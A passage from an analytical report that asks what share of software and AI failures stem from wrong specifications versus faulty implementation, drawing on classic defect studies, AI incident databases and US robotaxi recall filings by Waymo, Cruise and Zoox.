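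Prokop remarks that the software in all these cases arguably "performed exactly as programmed". That is true of almost any software failure, including the hospital alarm with a single timer for the whole ward. We can't separate wrong requirements from faulty implementation without asking why people wrote the code as they did, and Prokop leaves that question for further study.

### Why the counts disagree

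Johnson and Holloway compare two studies of bug reports that used related methods but got very different results. Beizer examined more than 16,000 reports from large software projects funded by the US government and attributed 8 percent to requirements. Vinter built on Beizer's work, examining more than 1,000 reports from seven projects on embedded systems (computers built into other equipment), and attributed 24 percent to requirements. Lutz and Mikulski describe a separate study in which Lauesen and Vinter examined 200 defect reports from a product already on sale and found requirements defects in about half.

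| Source | Records | What the coders counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lauesen and Vinter | 200 defect reports after a product's release | Requirements defects | About 50% |
| HSE | 34 control-system incidents | Inadequate specification as the primary cause | 44% |
| Prokop | 55 incidents, mostly in aerospace | Code whose addition could have prevented the incident | 40% |
| Vinter | Over 1,000 bug reports | "Requirements", one of nine categories | 24% |
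| Lutz and Mikulski | 326 test reports | New or misunderstood requirements | 20% |
| Lutz and Mikulski | 189 critical reports from flight | New or misunderstood requirements | 13% |
| Beizer | Over 16,000 bug reports | "Requirements", in a scheme of several dozen terms | 8% |

Johnson and Holloway doubt that US government projects were so much better at requirements than the companies Vinter studied. They attribute the gap to the category schemes. Vinter used nine broad categories, while Beizer used several dozen terms, so a bug that Vinter had to classify as a requirements problem might have fit a more specific term in Beizer's list. This is plausible, but Johnson and Holloway did not test it by sorting one set of reports under both schemes. The projects also differed, and a program embedded in a machine may depend on more assumptions about its surroundings than an office system does.

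Even Vinter's 24 percent contains several kinds of mistake. Misunderstandings, typically disagreements about how to interpret a requirement, made up 48 percent of it, changed requirements 27 percent, and missing constraints 19 percent. Only the missing constraints are clearly gaps in the specification, and they amount to less than 5 percent of all the bug reports. A misunderstanding would also count as a specification problem if the wording was ambiguous, but a developer who misread a clear sentence made an implementation error. Depending on how many of the misunderstandings came from ambiguous wording, the specification share could be anywhere from about 5 to 16 percent of all the bug reports, before counting any of the changed requirements.

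### Hindsight bias

Johnson and Holloway mainly object that analysts often find a requirements failure because they already know that an accident happened, which is hindsight bias. As they paraphrase it, the reasoning is roughly that the engineers would have fixed the problem if they had known about it, so whoever gathered the requirements must have failed. But this argument applies equally well to a cracked circuit board, a typing mistake or a wrong threshold.

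They describe other habits that lead analysts to blame requirements. Requirements work comes first in most projects, so an analyst who traces an accident back through time will usually end up at requirements, and may mistake the earliest stage for the deepest cause. Accident reports seldom describe how a company developed its software, and some analysts treat that omission as evidence that the company handled requirements badly. Researchers who promote a method have an interest in showing that it would have prevented a famous accident. To do so, they would have to show that engineers using the method would have noticed the problem beforehand, which is much harder than finding a fault that somebody has deliberately planted.

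The "over 90 percent" figure has spread without a study that anyone can check. Ladkin used it in an analysis of the Ariane 5 rocket's first flight and attributed it to "a JPL study that has become folklore", but did not name its authors. Johnson and Holloway treat such figures as sweeping generalisations that rest on authority. At JPL, Lutz and Mikulski counted critical problems on spacecraft in flight and arrived at 13 percent.

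Ladkin may still have been right that the Ariane 5 failure came from its requirements. The rocket reused navigation software from Ariane 4, which had a lower horizontal velocity. Ariane 5's velocity was too large for the 16-bit number the program tried to store it in, so both navigation units failed and the rocket was lost. Prokop counts this as a programming mistake that involved no missing code. Ladkin argues that the program met the Ariane 4 requirements and that nobody included the velocity limit in the Ariane 5 requirements. If so, this was a specification error under the coding rule, because a programmer working only from the specification could not have avoided it.

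### One engine failure, two readings

Johnson and Holloway develop their argument through an incident in Australia. In October 2002, a few minutes after a Boeing 717 took off from Launceston, fuel stopped flowing to its right engine. The crew had no warning, but landed safely on the other engine. Each engine had an electronic controller with two channels, A and B, in case one failed. Both channels in the right engine's controller had failed, so the controller cut the power to a fuel valve, and a spring closed it.

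According to the investigators' reconstruction, channel A failed because some bits in its unused memory, which the programmers had filled with ones, had flipped to zeros. A checksum, a number that a program recomputes to detect corrupted memory, no longer matched, so the channel shut down. Channel B failed because repeated heating and cooling had cracked the solder joints at five resistors.

One can read this as a requirements failure caused by a false domain assumption. The programmers assumed that their software would run in a more reliable environment than it did, and they chose ones as the filler although a one was more likely to flip than a zero. The manufacturer later changed the filler to zeros, which seems to confirm this reading.

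But there may already have been a requirement that the controller tolerate flipped bits. If so, the requirement was sound, the design violated it, and testing should have revealed the problem. Johnson and Holloway accept that either reading can be argued for. They add that the choice of filler might be part of detailed design rather than requirements work.

Both readings also leave out channel B. The engine would have kept running if either channel had worked, and cracked solder is a hardware problem. The two channels used the same type of resistor, so heat could damage both in the same way. About three weeks later, the left engine of the same aircraft lost power, and inspectors found cracked joints in both channels of its controller. Six days after that, an American crew reported a similar failure.

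Under the coding rule, the Launceston incident is an implementation error if somebody had required the controller to tolerate flipped bits, and otherwise a mixed case. It cannot be a pure specification error, because the solder joints fell short of any sensible requirement and the engine would have kept running if they had held. A study that allows only one cause per incident could have classified it under requirements, design or hardware.

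The manufacturer, the airline and the regulator responded with modified circuit boards, new software, better maintenance warnings and more frequent checks of the fault codes. None of these measures dealt with how the manufacturer wrote its requirements. Johnson and Holloway suggest that investigators may be missing a chance to prevent similar mistakes in future products, or may have decided that perfect requirements are impossible and that making existing aircraft safe is more useful.

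Johnson and Holloway acknowledge that they analysed only one accident in detail, and do not deny that requirements problems are important. Their case shows that the label can hide other causes, but not how often it does. The opposite bias is also possible, because an investigator who stops at the first cracked joint or faulty line of code will never ask whether the specification was adequate. A count based on such investigations would understate the share of failures caused by poor specifications.

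### What carries over to AI

None of these percentages can serve as an estimate for AI systems. The studies have no category for a performance shortfall, because the systems they cover were mostly hand-written. For the simulated car that failed to brake for children, an analyst using HSE's stages could blame the specification, because nobody had asked for training examples of children, or design and implementation, because the detector missed pedestrians it should have seen. If such cases are common, the way analysts classify them could determine which category is larger.

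The samples also differ from AI products because many of the records come from spacecraft and aircraft, whose makers test and review software far more thoroughly than most companies do. Heavy testing removes implementation errors in particular, which raises the share of failures that come from other causes, such as wrong requirements.

Earlier studies found that requirements problems are often omissions. Missing requirements were involved in nearly half of the safety-related errors of understanding that Lutz studied, and were the most frequent requirements defect in Lauesen and Vinter's study. They were also the most frequent of the four kinds of discovery that Lutz and Mikulski distinguished. In one of their cases, debris temporarily blinded a spacecraft, and nobody had specified what it should do if that happened. Anyone classifying an AI failure should therefore look for conditions that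 the developers never mentioned as well as for wrong instructions. Hindsight bias can also distort judgments about omissions the most, which is one reason the coding rule calls for evidence from before the event.

The better studies also suggest how to count failures. Lutz and Mikulski had two people classify every report, which exposes disagreements, although a count may still need correction for reports that both people misclassify. HSE recorded both primary and secondary causes, so an incident like the one at Launceston can be listed with both of its causes. Prokop published the classification of every incident, so a reader who disagrees about Ariane 5 or the Mars Polar Lander can change that entry and recalculate the total.

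## What do AI incident databases say about causes?

The largest public collection of AI incidents has about 1,600 entries. Several teams of researchers have sorted some of them by cause, but their results don't show what share of the failures came from specification errors. Most entries are based on news stories, which rarely mention what the developers had required of the system, and most of the researchers' categories include both specification errors and implementation errors.

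### Two collections and a classifier

The AI Incident Database (AIID) has collected cases since November 2020. Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, describes it as a crowd-sourced repository of media reports. Reviewers check each submission before adding it, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025). Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) explain in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that the editors accept any "alleged harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system. An entry therefore doesn't mean that anyone has established what happened or why.

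AIID had 759 incidents in September 2024. By March 2026 it had 1,366, covered by 5,499 reports, according to figures quoted in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026). The incident numbering had reached 1618 by the end of July, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026).

The AIAAIC repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) draws on similar public reports, many of them from journalists. It had more than 800 cases when *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) used it to study why AI products fail.

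All the incidents in MIT's AI Incident Tracker come from AIID, so adding the two databases' totals would count them twice. The tracker uses a language model to classify AIID's reports. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the original version, in which the model summarises the reports on each incident and assigns risk categories. It rates the severity of the harm in a separate step that leaves out the journalists' commentary, because that commentary had led to misclassifications. In spot checks, the model's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20 percent of incidents. MIT says the tool now agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, but still advises treating trends as indicative.

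The tracker's "causal" labels record whether a human or an AI system caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. They do not describe engineering causes. MIT reports that only 2 percent of incidents have the label "pre-deployment", but developers' mistakes could have caused a larger share of the harm, because a threshold set wrongly before launch does its damage afterwards.

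About half of the incidents are labelled "intentional". AIID's recent entries show a similar pattern. Atherton sorts the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 by theme, and 27 involve scams, 25 political manipulation, 12 sexual imagery and 12 other misuse of synthetic media. These 76 incidents are 51 percent of the total, although a few were unintentional, such as a chatbot mistaking a genuine video for a fake.

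The coding rule excludes deliberate abuse unless the makers had required the software to refuse. For example, when a scammer clones a daughter's voice to fake a kidnapping, the software usually does what the scammer wants. Including such cases can greatly change the share of incidents classed as specification errors. If 20 of 100 incidents are specification errors and 50 are deliberate abuse, specification errors make up 20 percent of all incidents but 40 percent of those that remain when abuse is excluded.

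Deliberate abuse also makes trends hard to interpret. MIT finds that the proportion of incidents attributed to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025. Systems may have become more reliable, but the proportion would also have fallen if the number of such failures had stayed the same while scams increased. The proportion of incidents involving fraud and manipulation did rise every year.

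### What reporters can see

AIID was not designed as a sample of AI failures. At least 15 of the 148 new entries concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton, an editor of the database, noticed manipulated videos around an election there and searched back through the local news. In the previous three months, Atherton had run similar searches of news from the Balkans and elsewhere in Southeastern Europe. Atherton warns against using such clusters to measure how often harm occurs.

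Journalists also choose what to cover. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues that AIID has too many incidents that grab attention or fit a current debate. The database probably has too few cases of what Hoffmann calls integration harm, where a system works as intended but does damage in the setting where people use it.

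A database of news stories understates the share of failures that come from specification errors if many of those errors cause harm without a crash or an arrest for a reporter to write about. Starbucks used software to match workers' shifts to predicted customer numbers. The software cut costs, but workers got short notice of their shifts and their weekly hours varied dramatically. In Chicago, police introduced a system that listens for gunfire. It sent officers out about 70 times a day, and they became slower to respond to emergency calls. An evaluation established this slowdown only years after the system was introduced. Neither case involved a crash or an arrest to report, and both look like specification errors.

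Some implementation errors are just as hard to see from outside. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) classified 874 AIID incidents and traced only four to the data used for a model's initial training. The paper points out that AIID contains few reports of data problems because it records what users experience. Users who notice that a product is unreliable can't tell whether somebody mislabelled its training examples. There is no good way to tell whether incident databases miss more requirements errors or more implementation errors.

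Even a reported cause may not be enough to classify a failure. In March 2026, two delivery robots from different companies crashed into bus shelters in Chicago within two days of each other. AIID's title for one incident gives no cause. According to its title for the other, the robot failed to detect glass. That crash resulted from a performance shortfall if the robot's makers had required it to stop for any obstacle, but from a specification error if they had assumed that it would never meet a glass wall.

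Entries also differ in how many failures and people they cover. One AIID entry is about a humanoid robot that reportedly kicked a boy at a demonstration, and another is about moderation software at Discord that reportedly banned more than 8,000 people over harmless images. Paeth and colleagues add that news reports and official investigations often group many crashes together without technical details that would distinguish them. The percentage of entries with a given cause therefore doesn't measure the percentage of failures with that cause, let alone the percentage of people harmed.

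### What reporting laws add

Aviation has long had mandatory incident reports that include an analysis of what went wrong. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, noted that AI had no equivalent. Legislators have since introduced some duties to report incidents, but these have added little to the public evidence on causes.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to report "serious" incidents to national authorities. It also requires providers of high-risk systems to investigate these incidents, which could produce the engineering evidence that news stories lack. But the Act does not require anyone to publish the individual reports.

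California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, is narrower. It covers developers of the most powerful models and a short list of "critical safety incidents", such as a theft of model weights that leads to death or injury. Developers must normally notify the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. They must give the date, a short description and why the incident qualifies, but they need not give a cause. The law exempts these reports from public-records requests, and the office's first anonymised summary is not due until 2027.

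Better reporting forms would help identify causes. CSET has proposed a template for mandatory reports that includes technical data about the system as well as the harm and its circumstances. However, Paeth and colleagues expect gaps even where reporting is mandatory, because developers don't always know what happened. A customer may have modified the model, or the logs may be incomplete or destroyed.

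### A "specification" label that means something else

An early scheme from CSET for labelling the causes of incidents in the AI Incident Database has a category called "Specification". The database's *CSETv0* summary covers 100 incidents, each classified independently by two annotators. They labelled 45 incidents "Specification", 35 "Robustness" and 16 "Assurance", and marked the cause of 22 as unknown. The total is 118 because an incident can have more than one label.

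CSET's "Specification" label applies to 45 percent of the incidents, or 58 percent (45 ÷ 78) if we leave out the 22 with unknown causes and assume that none of them also has another label. But the label is too broad to separate wrong requirements from faulty implementation. CSET applies it when the system's behaviour did not align with "the true intentions of its designer, operator, etc", which describes almost any malfunction. The single timer in the hospital alarm would qualify, although it is plainly an implementation error.

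"Robustness" means the system operated unsafely because of its environment or the inputs it received. This would include the cancer model's failure at the second hospital, which is a specification error under the coding rule. CSET's two main labels could therefore nearly reverse the distinction, and the 45 percent is not an estimate of the specification share.

The same annotators also recorded intent. They judged that 72 of the 100 incidents were accidents, in which the system acted unexpectedly, that in four it acted more or less as somebody responsible for it had expected, and that the other 24 were unclear. A system can act unexpectedly and still do what it was built to do, so these counts don't show how many systems did. For example, a hospital that buys an alarm with the wrong threshold will be surprised when it stays silent, even though the alarm works as specified.

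### Causes inferred from similar cases

Pittaras and McGregor designed the Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy for incidents whose causes outsiders can't observe. An annotator first identifies the system's goal, such as translation, which is usually obvious from the news reports. The annotator then looks up earlier incidents involving systems with the same goal, decides which technologies the system probably used, and infers likely technical causes from those incidents and expert knowledge. Each label is either "known", meaning nearly certain, or "potential", meaning the annotator is fairly confident in it.

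Their first report covered 41 incidents, with an average of 1.20 goals, 2.43 technologies and 3.78 technical causes each. Annotators marked just over 51 percent of the labels as only potential. This figure includes goal labels, so it probably understates the uncertainty about causes. The averages imply about 304 labels (41 × 7.41), of which about 156 were potential. If annotators were sure of all 49 goals, then about 61 percent of the other 255 labels, which cover technologies and technical causes, were only potential.

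Using old labels to guide new ones lets annotators draw on experience, but it can spread mistakes. If an early annotator guesses wrongly why a face recognition system failed, that guess becomes part of the evidence used to label the next such failure. Pittaras and McGregor partly guard against this by having annotators quote the relevant passages and explain their reasoning, so that others can correct them.

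By 2024, 188 incidents had GMF labels. In the AI Incident Database's *GMF* summary for July 2026, the most frequent known causes are generalisation failure (68 incidents), unsafe exposure or access (47), lack of transparency (42), distributional bias (39) and the hazard of generating misinformation (36). The most frequent potential causes are a limited dataset (26), distributional bias (25) and generalisation failure (24).

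A generalisation failure means a model does badly on inputs unlike its training examples. It can be either a performance shortfall or a specification error, and GMF labels do not distinguish the two. "Lack of transparency" describes a property of a system rather than the reason it failed.

Even a complete GMF count would understate the share of failures caused by specification errors, because GMF covers only technical failures. Paeth and colleagues note that AIID also includes incidents in which AI does harm without any technical failure. Some of these are deliberate abuse, but others, such as the Starbucks scheduling software incident, are clear specification errors.

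Most AIID entries have no such labels. Krawczyk and colleagues found that the database reliably records basic facts, such as the date and the company involved, but contributors fill in the optional classifications inconsistently.

### Products that did not work

Raji and colleagues narrowed their 800 AIAAIC cases to 283, dating from 2012 to 2021. They kept a case if the product was said to use AI or data and if a failure of the technology caused the harm. They then tagged the cases repeatedly, merging and regrouping the tags into a taxonomy with four main groups. They illustrated each category with well-known examples but did not publish how many cases it contained.

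Their first group is impossible tasks, such as inferring criminality from a person's face. They also include predictive policing, arguing that accurate data on where crimes occur does not and never will exist. These are specification errors under the coding rule.

Two of the three kinds of engineering failure are design failures and implementation failures. Design failures include choosing a poor target variable, or putting too much weight on catching offenders and too little on protecting innocent people. Whether these are specification errors depends on what else the developers had required, as with the cancer model's loss function. Implementation failures occur when developers carry out a reasonable plan badly, as when Idaho built a benefits formula from corrupt records. They correspond well to this report's implementation errors.

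The remaining engineering failures are missing safety features. In 2014, Nest Labs recalled a smoke and carbon monoxide alarm that users could silence by waving at it. The company had found in testing that people could also switch it off by accident. Raji and colleagues blame the lack of a failsafe, since no sensor can recognise a wave perfectly. Applying the coding rule leads to a similar conclusion, because the designers could have foreseen the problem and required a safeguard.

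Failures after deployment have mixed causes. In one case of poor robustness, Google's search engine answered a question about what to do during a seizure with a list of things not to do. The requirement to give the right advice was sound, so this was a performance shortfall. Other failures come from uses the designers didn't plan for. The Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of one year's face recognition searches, which greatly increased the chance of false matches. This was a specification error if the designers could have foreseen it and had the software reject bad images.

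The last group, communication failures, covers false or misleading claims about a product. In 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Amazon's face recognition software at its default setting and found that it wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police mugshots. Amazon replied that police should use a confidence threshold of 95 or 99 percent, but it had been promoting the service with thresholds of 80 or 85. At least one police client said it did not know it needed to change the default. If Amazon assumed that police would raise the threshold, it made a false domain assumption, which is a specification error, though the misleading advice was not itself a fault in the software.

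Raji and colleagues argue that people who worry about AI with misspecified objectives assume the industry can make systems carry out any clearly stated objective, when many products do not work at all. Their cases do show that AI systems fail at sound tasks and that these failures cause harm. They can't show that such failures outnumber specification errors, because the team selected cases where the technology had failed and published no counts. Several of their categories also consist largely of specification errors, and their cases end in 2021, before chatbots built on large language models came into wide use.

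### Two larger counts

Hoffmann's study has six categories for how harm comes about. Three are intentional: harm by design, misuse and attacks on AI systems. The other three are AI failures, failures of human oversight and integration harm. Hoffmann developed the categories from more than 200 AIID incidents that were not randomly selected, then tested the categories on a random sample of 200.

AI failures contributed to 89 of the 200 cases, or 44.5 percent, more than any other mechanism. But Hoffmann defines them broadly, as errors, malfunctions, declining performance and biased output. One example is COMPAS, software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled black defendants as high risk almost twice as often as white defendants. If its developers required only overall accuracy and it achieved that, the bias was a specification error. The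 89 cases could therefore contain any mixture of specification and implementation errors.

In another 48 cases, Hoffmann could not tell whether somebody had misused an ordinary AI model or built one to do harm. That depends only on who made the system and why. Classifying a failure under the coding rule requires knowing in detail what the makers required of the system, which outsiders are even less likely to discover.

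Gao and colleagues took their categories from interviews with 16 software developers about what worried them. Two of the researchers then assigned one or more categories to each of the 874 incidents that AIID contained in January 2025.

| Category | Incidents | Share of 874 |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable or fragile model | 440 | 50.3% |
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 283 | 32.4% |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 270 | 30.9% |
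| Malicious use | 242 | 27.7% |
| Data used for fine-tuning | 66 | 7.6% |
| Data management | 27 | 3.1% |
| Leaks of private data | 18 | 2.1% |
| Data used for initial training | 4 | 0.5% |

After two practice rounds of 50 incidents, the two annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.71, which is good by the standards of such work. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. If two people would agree on half of the labels by luck, a kappa of 0.71 means that they agreed on about 86 percent (50 + 0.71 × 50). This shows that two people can read the same news story in the same way, but the story itself may give the wrong cause.

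Counting irresponsible use as specification errors and unreliable models as implementation errors gives only a rough estimate of the specification share, 38 percent (270 ÷ 710). Irresponsible use typically means relying on an AI system without human checks, as when a company automated its layoffs, and designers can often foresee that. But the categories overlap, with about 1.5 labels per incident, so many incidents could be counted as both kinds of error. Gao and colleagues also did not ask whether an unreliable model had failed to meet a requirement. A driving system that misidentifies an object might have been operating outside the conditions its designers had planned for.

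### The categories under the coding rule

The next table shows how the coding rule would classify most cases in each category. "Could be either" means the verdict depends on requirements that the category doesn't include. The last column lists categories that describe something other than a mistake in the specification or the system, such as a user's bad intentions. The table includes only the common GMF labels.

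| Scheme | Mostly specification | Mostly implementation | Could be either | Fits neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, CSETv0 | None | None | Specification; robustness; assurance | Unknown |
| AI Incident Database, GMF | None | Limited dataset | Generalisation failure; distributional bias | Unsafe exposure or access; lack of transparency; misinformation hazard |
| Raji and colleagues | Impossible tasks; missing safety features; unanticipated interactions | Implementation failures | Design failures; robustness issues | Adversarial attacks; communication failures |
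| Hoffmann | Integration harm | None | AI failures; failures of human oversight | Harm by design; misuse; attacks |
| Gao and colleagues | Irresponsible or unintended use | Data problems | Unreliable model; harmful output; leaks | Malicious use |
| MIT, causal labels | None | None | None | Entity; intent; timing |

The last column has exceptions, such as attacks that get past a required safeguard, or Amazon's misleading advice if it accompanied a false assumption about police customers.

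Nearly all the largest counts are in the "could be either" column, including Gao's 440 unreliable models, Hoffmann's 89 AI failures and the 68 generalisation failures in GMF. Raji and colleagues come closest to separating the two kinds of error, but they published no numbers. So none of the published totals can be used to calculate the share of failures caused by wrong specifications under the coding rule. Someone would have to reclassify the individual incidents.

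### When the cause itself is ambiguous

Reclassifying the incidents would still leave disagreements. Hoffmann, like Raji and colleagues, discusses a case in which the testing company ETS used voice recognition to look for cheating in English tests taken by foreign students in Britain. The software flagged 97 percent of the tests as suspicious. Human reviewers then declared 58 percent invalid and the rest questionable, and the government began cancelling visas.

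Raji and colleagues classify this as a design failure, because the system emphasized finding cheats over protecting people who had not cheated. Hoffmann classifies it as a failure of human oversight, because the reviewers should have noticed the problem. Both explanations are reasonable and may both be true. Under the coding rule, the classification depends on what rate of false accusations ETS or the government had been willing to accept. Experts' estimates of the system's actual rate ranged from 1 to 30 percent. Without evidence of a required rate, the case is undetermined.

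Paeth and colleagues found more general sources of ambiguity when they reviewed AIID and two of its taxonomies. Some incidents have no clear beginning or end. For instance, it is unclear when the faulty parts of the algorithm in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal came into use. Developers may also replace the model or add safeguards during a long incident, so a cause identified for one version may not apply to the next.

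Other harms are spread so thinly that it is hard to say whom they affected. For example, YouTube reportedly recommended videos about election fraud disproportionately to people who already doubted an election result. This may have damaged society even if no viewer could show an injury. In such a case, an investigator would struggle to establish that a failure occurred, let alone what caused it.

Paeth and colleagues also stress that linking a harm to an AI system means judging whether the harm would have happened if the system had behaved differently. Sometimes nobody can find out. The coding rule adds a second question, whether the harm would have happened if the system had met its requirements. To answer it, an investigator needs both the requirements and a record of what the system did, and news stories seldom contain either. Anyone who applied the rule to AIID using only the attached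 reports would probably have to leave most entries undetermined.

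## What do recalls and investigations of automated vehicles show?

When a robotaxi company finds a safety defect in its cars, it has to report the defect to the US government, which publishes the report. Unlike a journalist, the company has the car's logs and knows what its engineers changed afterwards. Between March 2022 and November 2026, companies filed at least 19 recalls of automated driving systems, meaning software that does all of the driving. Under the coding rule, 14 came from implementation errors, nearly all performance shortfalls, and only one came from a specification error alone. But the cause of three of the five largest recalls is undetermined, and companies rarely reveal their software's requirements.

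### What a recall report contains

The reports are named after Part 573 of the federal rules on vehicle defects. A manufacturer files one after determining that its product has a safety defect or violates a federal safety standard, according to the annual review of recalls by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026). The form has fields for the number of vehicles or units affected, the defect, the danger it creates and its cause. Other fields cover the chronology of how the company found the problem, the remedy, and how the new version differs from the old one.

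These details can change how a failure is classified. In June 2026, CBS News reported in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* that the cars' software had failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones. Anyone classifying the failure from that sentence would record a performance shortfall. But Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives a second possible cause: the software put too much weight on avoiding other hazards.

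Companies also amend their reports. In the first version of its report, from June, Waymo described the remedy only as software improvements and extra operating procedures. The July version lists separate changes to how the cars recognise construction zones and to how they rank those zones against other dangers.

The cause field is blank or marked "not reported" on ten of the forms, including all six that Waymo submitted between February 2024 and July 2026. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* have the same gap. The cause therefore has to be inferred from the descriptions of the defect and the remedy, which the company writes itself and has an incentive to word favourably.

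### Four recalls, step by step

**School buses.** In September 2025, Waymo's robotaxis began driving past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Drivers must wait while a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars stopped or slowed for the bus but then drove on too early. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions, and it recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles.

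The cause field is blank, but the defect description explains much of what happened. Waymo also designs its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. In these incidents, the software calculated that the car might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, so the car drove on. The feature already existed, but the behaviour appeared only with a software release dated 20 August, in which Waymo changed how the car predicts what other road users intend to do.

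The coding rule starts with what Waymo had required. The report quotes no requirement about school buses, but the cars were already stopping for them, and a requirement to stop for a school bus plainly implies staying stopped until its lights go off. The cars broke that requirement, and a system that met it would have avoided the danger.

The danger also depended on a gap in the specification. One rule required the cars to keep clear of the bus, another required them to wait for it, and nothing ensured that waiting came first. A routine safety analysis should have revealed the conflict. Waymo's remedy fits this reading, since the new software no longer ranks keeping clear above waiting. The old ranking had caused no known trouble until the new predictions triggered it, which makes this a mixed case. Confidence in this classification is only medium because Waymo does not say whether the predictions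 were wrong. If the cars really were in the bus's way, the conflict between the two rules was the whole cause, and this was a specification error.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query to examine whether the fix worked, according to The Machine Record (2026), a public register of incidents involving robots. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. NHTSA's investigators found that most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the update on 17 November 2025.

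That is weaker evidence against the fix than it seems, because the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months when Waymo replaced it, and almost 12 months then passed before the query opened. For example, if there had been 20 incidents in the two months before the fix and 24 in the 12 months after it, most would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate had fallen from 10 to 2.

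The later incidents may also have a different cause. During its original investigation, NHTSA requested information on any case of a car passing a school bus with its stop arm out, but Waymo's recall covers only cars that stopped or were stopping and then moved off. If the newer incidents involve cars that never detected the stop arm, they are performance shortfalls and the verdict on the recall can stand. If the cars are still stopping and then leaving, Waymo's diagnosis was incomplete.

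**Floodwater.** On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but still drove in. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles and again leaves the cause blank.

The car detected the water, so whether the requirement or the implementation was wrong depends on what Waymo required the car to do next. Slowing down is a plausible requirement for water of unknown depth, because cars can safely drive through most of the water they meet. If that was the requirement, the car met it and the requirement was wrong. The implementation was faulty if Waymo had required the car to stop. Waymo's description, that a car "may slow but not stop", is consistent with both explanations.

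On the day of the incident, Waymo barred its cars from driving in places and weather where fast roads were more likely to flood. Narrowing the conditions of use is usually a sign of a specification error, but a company can do that within hours whatever the cause, and Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed. A specification error is the more likely cause, but we have low confidence in this classification.

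**Construction zones.** Waymo's report on its recall of 3,871 vehicles describes 13 events. In six of them, all in Phoenix in April 2026, cars failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them, which is a performance shortfall. In the other seven, all on one day in May, cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo attributes these seven to wrong priorities "and/or" a failure to recognise the zone.

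If the software recognised a construction zone but entered it to avoid something it ranked as worse, engineers may have chosen a bad ranking, which would be a specification error. But the remedy includes a change for each possible cause, and Waymo does not say how many of the seven events each cause accounts for. The recall as a whole is therefore undetermined. A coder forced to choose would have to pick performance shortfall, since it accounts for at least six of the 13 events.

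**Lane crossings.** In August 2025, a robotaxi from Zoox, an Amazon company, made a wide right turn and stopped partly in the opposite lane. By early December, Zoox had found 62 cases of its cars crossing a lane line unnecessarily at or near intersections, none of which led to a collision. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) covers 332 vehicles. Its cause field lists mislabelled double-parked vehicles, unexpected changes of route, and poorly executed attempts to avoid blocking cross traffic.

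Staying in lane was a sound requirement, but the software failed to meet it in several ways. For example, a car that mistakes ordinary traffic for a parked vehicle may try to drive around it. The attempts to keep the intersection clear resemble Waymo's school-bus problem, because the car broke one good rule while trying to follow another, but Zoox attributes the problem to how the car carried out these attempts rather than to the rule. Confidence in classifying this case as a performance shortfall is medium because Zoox does not say how many of the 62 cases had each cause.

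### Wrong predictions

In six of the other recalls, cars wrongly predicted what another road user would do. Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024) sorted Californian test disengagements from 2022 and 2023 in *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*. Prediction was the largest category there too, at about 24 percent of disengagements with a known cause, ahead of planning at 21 percent and perception at 17 percent. They caution that their categories mostly describe what the system did badly and do not identify root causes.

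Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, filed four of the 19 recalls. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022) describes a crash involving a robotaxi that was turning left across oncoming traffic. Another car was approaching at about 40 mph in a 25 mph lane reserved for buses and right turns. The Cruise software predicted that the other car would turn right, into the robotaxi's path, and braked hard. The other car went straight and hit the robotaxi's rear side. Cruise had recorded one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns.

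This failure is better classed as a performance shortfall, because Cruise's remedy was to improve the software's predictions. One could also call it a false domain assumption that drivers in a turning lane will turn. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes a similarly ambiguous case. In Phoenix, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car misjudged how the pickup would move and hit it, and several minutes later a second Waymo car did the same. The engineers may have assumed that a towed vehicle follows the one in front, but the report doesn't confirm this, and a requirement to avoid other vehicles covers oddly towed ones.

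Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes a crash in which a car braked too late and hit a bus with two sections. The software had detected both sections, but as the bus pulled out, the rear section hid the front. The software kept calculating as if the front section were moving forward and pulling the rear along, when the bus was slowing down. Cruise traced the mistake to a January 2023 software release but does not say whether it was in a learned model or in hand-written code, so this performance shortfall could be a coding fault on the strict reading.

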